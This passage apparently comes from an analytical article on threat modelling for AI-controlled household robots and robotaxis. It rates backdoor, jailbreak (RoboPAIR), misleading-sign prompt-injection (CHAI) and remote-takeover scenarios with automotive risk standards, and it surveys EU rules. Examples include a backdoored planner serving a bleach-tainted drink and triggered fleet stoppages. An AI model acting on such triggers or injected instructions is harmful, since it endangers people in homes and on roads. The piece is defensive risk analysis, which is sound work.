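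A ban can cover some uses of an object instead of the whole object. A rule that knives stay in the cutting board area would stop the robot in *BEAT* from carrying one to the sofa, and a cutting skill that accepts only food would have refused to cut the hand. Neither rule would protect a person whose fingers are on the board next to the apple. A strict list of bans may also defeat the purpose of a robot for the people who need one most, such as someone who can't get out of bed and wants it to bring medicine and warm up soup.

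The remaining defense is for the robot to ask a human for confirmation. An owner asked to confirm "cut hand" would refuse, which would end the attack. These requests would be little trouble if the robot made them only before using heat, blades, medicine or chemicals. If it asked before every action, 20 tasks a day of 10 steps each would mean 200 questions, and the owner would soon agree to all of them without reading them.

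Asking for confirmation works badly for the contaminated coffee, because anybody would say yes to "Shall I pour the coffee into this cup?" The robot would have to add that the cup held bleach ten minutes ago, which requires a reliable record of the cup that the planner can't edit. Even then, a person with dementia or a child alone in the kitchen might agree. In those homes the robot should ask someone else, such as a relative with a phone, though that relative could be the attacker, and may take an hour to reply while the soup is on the hob.

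## Rating how likely and how serious each scenario is

Companies can't protect every home against every attacker, so they have to decide which scenarios to spend time and money on. Carmakers have a standard procedure for this, and most of it would also work for household robots.

### How carmakers rate a threat

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, describes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. Analysts first list what they want to protect, such as the braking software, and the damage scenarios that tampering could cause, such as a rear-end collision. They then trace the attack paths, which are the steps an attacker could take to cause that harm. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts can work backwards from the harm or forwards from known weaknesses. Working backwards suits backdoors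 better, because a manufacturer that knew about the weakness in its model would already have removed it.

The analysts then give each scenario two ratings. The first, impact, is how bad the harm would be for road users. They rate it separately for safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety levels come from ISO 26262, the standard for accidental faults in cars, and run from no injury to injuries that may well be fatal.

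Analysts rate an attack's feasibility, meaning how easy it would be, from very low to high. The rating depends on how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attacker needs, and on how long they have access. For a backdoor, analysts have to rate the feasibility of both planting it and activating it.

An attack is no easier than its hardest step, and an attacker with several paths will take the easiest one. In symbols,

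$$\text{feasibility} = \max_{\text{paths}}\ \min_{\text{steps}}\ f(\text{step}),$$

where $f$ is the rating of a single step. (This flatters the attacker a little, since five difficult steps in a row are harder than one.) A matrix then turns impact and feasibility into a risk value. Companies can choose their own, and a common version looks like this:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
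|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix doesn't measure whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. This omission is reasonable because, as UL Solutions' *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* points out, manufacturers can't foresee what attackers will want or be able to do in future, and a car may stay on the road for 15 years. Without a measure of motive, however, a risk value of 4 doesn't predict whether an attack will happen. A threat model still has to identify who would gain from an attack, or the manufacturer may spend its budget on preventing attacks that are easy and harmful but benefit nobody.

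UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and show how they protect each type of vehicle before they can sell it. They usually meet these requirements by following ISO/SAE 21434, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. The United States doesn't apply it, so the robotaxis in San Francisco and Austin don't have to comply with it.

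### Which rules cover household robots

In the EU, several laws together do for household robots what Regulation 155 does for cars. The most relevant to dangerous movement is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a machine's control system to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The regulation excludes ordinary household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so it probably doesn't cover a robot vacuum, but a humanoid robot that lifts hot pans is harder to classify.

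Some manufacturers wanted more time. In January, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry position, warned that people could interpret the new requirements in different ways. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay. According to IBF Solutions, it argued that the dangers of remote access weren't new, and that companies that had done nothing so far wouldn't act if they had longer. It isn't clear whether the cybersecurity provisions were delayed. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from July 2026, still gives January 2027 as the start date for the regulation as a whole, and manufacturers would be wise to plan for that.

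The EU's AI Act might have done more about backdoors, because it sets rules for how developers manage their training data. But on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU approved a delay until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is part of a product, according to its *Timeline*. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the same reform removed AI safety components in machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules yet, so neither law currently requires anyone to check a robot's training data.

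The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including robots but not cars that need type approval. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. The rest of the law, including a duty to provide security updates, applies from 11 December 2027. The law should help most against remote takeover and less against backdoors, since a manufacturer can't report or repair a backdoor it doesn't know about.

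The robot safety standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including ones that fetch and carry in the home, and deals mainly with accidental hazards such as collisions. Engineers estimate how often a part will fail by chance, but those estimates don't account for an attacker who can choose when it fails. A gripper that opens by accident once in 100,000 grasps will nearly always drop something harmless, such as a sock or an empty cup, but a backdoor could make it open when it is holding a pot of boiling water.

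### Three scenarios side by side

The ratings in the table are all judgements. They cover an insurance crash like the one in *Stop-and-Go*, a contaminated drink like those in HarmPlan, and a ransom demand backed by a backdoor in a robotaxi fleet. ISO/SAE 21434 is a standard for road vehicles, so the drink is rated with the people in the home in place of road users.

| | Staged crash | Contaminated drink | Fleet stoppage |
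|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | A fraud group | A relative or carer | An extortionist |
| Damage | Bent bumper, sore neck | One person swallows a cleaning product | Stranded passengers, lost revenue |
| Attack path | Alter the car's controller, slow down in front of the car, make a claim | Alter the planner, present the trigger, wait for the victim to drink | Alter the driving model, present the trigger to many cars, demand money |
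| Feasibility | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Safety impact | Moderate | Severe | Moderate |
| Financial impact | Moderate | Moderate | Negligible |
| Operational impact | Moderate | Negligible | Severe |
| Privacy impact | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| Highest risk value | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Feasibility is very low in all three cases, for different reasons. The fraud group would have to alter software that a carmaker develops and tests itself. The relative would have to alter a model to harm a single victim, then rely on a clumsy robot to complete a long plan. The extortionist needs a trigger that can reach hundreds of cars within hours but never occurred during testing.

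The safety impact of the bleach drink is severe because the victim could be a toddler or someone who can't push the cup away. A healthy adult would probably smell the bleach and put the cup down, so a moderate impact and a risk value of 1 might be fairer for a home with only healthy adults.

The stoppage is severe only for the vehicles' operation, since a car that won't move has lost its main function. Its safety impact would be higher if the cars stopped on motorways. The extortionist is targeting the company's revenue, but that loss isn't rated because the standard categories cover harm to road users. Analysts can add a category if they justify it, and a robotaxi company has an obvious reason to add one for lost revenue.

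The poisoned drink and the extortion stoppage both get a 2, so a company can use motive to choose which to deal with first. Some criminals make a living from extortion, while few people poison their relatives. A company that makes both cars and robots should therefore probably start with the stoppage, unless its robots are for people who need care.

### If the attacker controls the updates

The scenarios so far assume that the attacker alters one model before the manufacturer ships it. An attacker who controls the update channel doesn't need the behaviour to survive the manufacturer's training and testing, and can choose when it starts. Each cell in this table gives the feasibility and the resulting risk value.

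| Scenario | One altered model | Updates, if the attacker already controls them | Updates, including the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged crash | Very low, 1 | Medium, 2 | Low, 2 |
| Contaminated drink | Very low, 2 | Low, 3 | Very low, 2 |
| Fleet stoppage | Very low, 2 | High, 5 | Low, 3 |

The stoppage changes most when an attacker controls updates, because they no longer need a trigger. They don't really need a backdoor either, since they can send software that keeps the cars parked. In the staged crash, somebody still has to drive in front of each car. In the home, the attacker may be able to choose one robot, but the robot still has to complete the plan and the victim still has to drink.

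The last column depends heavily on the company. A low rating assumes that the company signs its updates and keeps the signing key away from its ordinary servers. Sammy Azdoufal's findings at Energize Lab suggest that some robot makers should be rated medium, which would raise the risk value of a stoppage to 4.

Many companies send a new software version to a few machines first. This would catch an update that stopped the machines immediately, but not one that worked normally for a month before stopping them. The company therefore also needs a way to restore an older version even when the new one blocks the change.

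### Why many experts would rate backdoors lower still

Attackers want a result, and they usually take the cheapest route to it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack real machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against sophisticated ones a priority. (A gradient is a quantity that many laboratory attacks calculate from the inside of a model.)

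In a 2023 talk about their work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident involving an adversarial example. They also examined a security company's detector for phishing websites, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

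Researchers also rarely ask what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost to the victim. They put the probability of data poisoning at roughly zero for an average company. They argue that an attacker who has to change a lot of data could probably use the time better, and that one with white-box access usually has an easier option. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could edit the patient's record instead. They looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with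 black-box or grey-box knowledge and found none.

An attack that fools a sign-recognition model may fail against a complete car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent cars made by popular brands, using printed patterns from three attacks that had worked in earlier research. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed on every run. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

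Wang and colleagues think a memory for signs may be a major reason most of the cars resisted the attacks. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. A pattern would have to fool such a car at every moment when it might detect the sign. When the researchers took this into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. However, the only car that the attacks fooled had this memory, and the car without it resisted every attack, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

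These attacks were not backdoors, and the cars drove at only 5 mph for safety. The memory would also make some attacks easier, because a car that detects a false sign once will keep treating it as real. But the tests show that results can differ greatly between a model and a commercial car, and backdoor researchers have barely begun to compare the two. Many of their best results require control of the training, most come from simulation, and their closest equivalent to a road test used cardboard boxes. A sceptic would tell manufacturers to secure their servers and install independent emergency brakes before spending anything on backdoor defences.

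### What the sceptics may be missing

Raff and colleagues' estimate of nearly zero is a judgement about an average company. They make an exception for companies whose models end up in other companies' products, and call poisoning through such a supply chain a realistic threat. Household robotics resembles that exception, because many developers start from the same few open models and shared recordings. An attacker who alters one of these may reach every product built on it without repeating the work. But with more copies in use, it is also more likely that some customer will trigger the planted behaviour by accident.

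A backdoor may also last longer than other kinds of access. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to stop a fleet during a crisis five years from now. If a software flaw has a 50% chance of surviving each year without anyone fixing it, the chance that it will still work is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

If a backdoor has an 80% chance of surviving each year's retraining, its chance of surviving five years is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. These survival rates are invented, and a company that replaced its model completely every year might do much better at removing backdoors. But an attacker who can wait has a reason to prefer the backdoor, even if it costs more and takes longer to plant.

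The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare for cars and robots than for phishing, because sabotage can look like a malfunction. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove that real attackers avoid computing gradients. Still, treating the absence of cases as a sign of stealth could justify almost any fear.

The sceptics are probably right about fraudsters, pranksters and most extortionists, who want quick results and have easier ways to get them. Their argument is much weaker for a patient state or an insider who already has access.

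### Other routes to the same harm

itemis' *Damage Scenario* includes the example of a vehicle being immobilised remotely. Attackers can do this by several paths, and the easiest one determines the feasibility rating, so a backdoor does not raise the rating if an unprotected server already makes it high.

A stranger in the street might be able to misdirect a self-driving vehicle with only a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading instructions where a machine's camera would see them. The attack worked in up to 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, an experimental driving system, and in more than 87% of tests with a robotic vehicle. The attacker had to know the system's task and its written instructions, but didn't touch or hack the vehicle.

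According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the driving tests used photographs of real roads, and the robotic vehicle was a small car in a university building. These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, especially given the traffic-sign tests. A sign's success also depends on its appearance. In one example, DriveLM correctly ignored a sign telling it to proceed while pedestrians were crossing, then obeyed one with the same word but a different appearance. The researchers don't fully understand why. A passer-by could also read the sign, although an attacker might remove it afterwards.

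Someone who can talk to a robot could try a jailbreak instead. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) presented RoboPAIR in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. In this program, one language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the robot's model accepts it. They tested it on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that they could address only by voice. The attack often reached a 100% success rate. In the driving test, the model had to plan dangerous manoeuvres for seven short video clips, so no car moved. The robot dog used GPT-3.5, and newer models might respond differently.

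Researchers disagree about how practical it is to jailbreak these robots. Robey and colleagues call RoboPAIR efficient because it needs only a few rounds, and Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that defeating all three systems took days. Huang and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation and significant access. Both descriptions can be fair, because RoboPAIR needs few attempts but requires information about which commands the robot accepts. In a home, an owner or relative is more likely than a stranger to have enough time alone with the robot.

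In a 2026 *Science Robotics* paper, Robey and several of the same researchers argue that the safety training used for chatbots isn't enough for robots, because the same action can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is nearby. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists their proposals: clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes information about safety. Written rules would probably do little against a backdoor, because an attacker has altered the model that has to follow them. Safety checks could help against both backdoors and jailbreaks if they don't depend on the same model.

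| Route | What the attacker needs | Machines at risk | What ends the attack | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sign | A place in the camera's view | Any susceptible machine that passes | Removing the sign | Photographs, simulations and a small car indoors |
| Jailbreak | A conversation with the robot | Usually one | Refusing or blocking the request | Tests on two robots and a driving model |
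| Remote takeover | A flaw in software, a radio link or a server | One, or a whole fleet | Fixing the flaw | Real intrusions and many demonstrations |
| Backdoor | Access to training or the model, then a trigger | Every copy that meets the trigger | Replacing the model | Mostly simulation |

Remote takeover is the most urgent problem today, because strangers have already used it to harass people in their homes. But Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest option. Analysts should therefore rate the risk of a backdoor in the model again after the company has blocked the other routes of attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

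### Would a backdoor pay?

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a fraud group can either brake in front of human drivers or pay someone to plant a backdoor in a popular car.

| | Human driver | Car with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparation ($K$) | $0 | $200,000 |
| Chance that the preparation works ($P$) | 100% | 50% |
| Payout for a successful claim ($G$) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
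| Chance that a staged crash leads to a payout ($s$) | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of each attempt ($c$) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of getting caught per attempt ($d$) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of getting caught ($L$) | $50,000 | $50,000 |

If the group makes $N$ attempts, its expected gain is

$$E = P \cdot N \cdot (sG - c - dL) - K.$$

Each attempt is worth $1,500 with a human driver and $4,500 with a working backdoor. After 20 attempts, the group can expect to gain $30,000 with human drivers but lose $155,000 with the backdoor. The backdoor would be the better choice at this scale only if planting it cost less than $15,000. That might be realistic for an insider who already has access, but is unlikely for an outsider who has to bribe one.

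The backdoor overtakes the ordinary fraud only after 267 attempts. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of being caught, the group has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting that far undetected. Different assumptions would move the break-even point.

A backdoor can score higher under the same formula when the gain from a single success is enormous, as it might be for a state. But money is a poor measure of what a state wants, and the formula omits the value of being able to wait before using the backdoor.

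### Common faults in published threat models

A threat model needs an answer to each of these problems before anyone can rate it.

- Nobody gains, as in the balloon experiment. A threat model should identify the attacker, what they get from the harm, and why they wouldn't choose a cheaper method.
- Nobody explains the activation, as with the kitchen knife in *BEAT*. A threat model should explain who presents the trigger, how they get access to the room or road, and how often the same thing would appear by chance.
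- Failure counts as success even if it hurts nobody. *BadVLA*'s score has this problem. In *CHAI*, an attack can succeed by slowing the machine's mission, aborting it or causing an unsafe manoeuvre, which have very different consequences on a road.
- The safeguards are missing. Suppose an attack succeeds in 98% of triggered trials. If the safeguards fail one time in ten, and a person is close enough to get hurt one time in twenty, the chance of an injury is $0.98 \times 0.1 \times 0.05$, or about 0.5% each time the trigger appears. The last two numbers are invented, and few papers on backdoors provide anything to replace them with.
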